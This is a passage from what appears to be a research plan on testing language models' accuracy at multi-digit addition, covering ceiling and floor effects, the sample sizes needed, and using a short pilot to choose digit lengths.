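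Finally, a test can be too easy or too hard to show what affects accuracy. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 89.7% on an arithmetic task in *Reasoning Gym*, which Stojanovski and colleagues describe as a ceiling effect. Detecting small differences near the ceiling requires large samples, such as about 1,140 problems per group for a drop from 98% to 96%. The same is true near zero, where Balter and colleagues found that many models scored once the arithmetic load passed 100.

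A short pilot can prevent this. Thirty random sums at each of several lengths measure accuracy only to within about 7 percentage points, but that is enough to find lengths at which a model gets between 60% and 90% right. The 8 and 14 digits in the plan suit a fairly weak model. For a stronger one, we might use 32 and 50 digits, which also leave a remainder of two, and raise the numbers of carries and borderline columns to match. We can't compare the overall accuracy of two models tested at different lengths, but we can still compare which features make sums harder for each.
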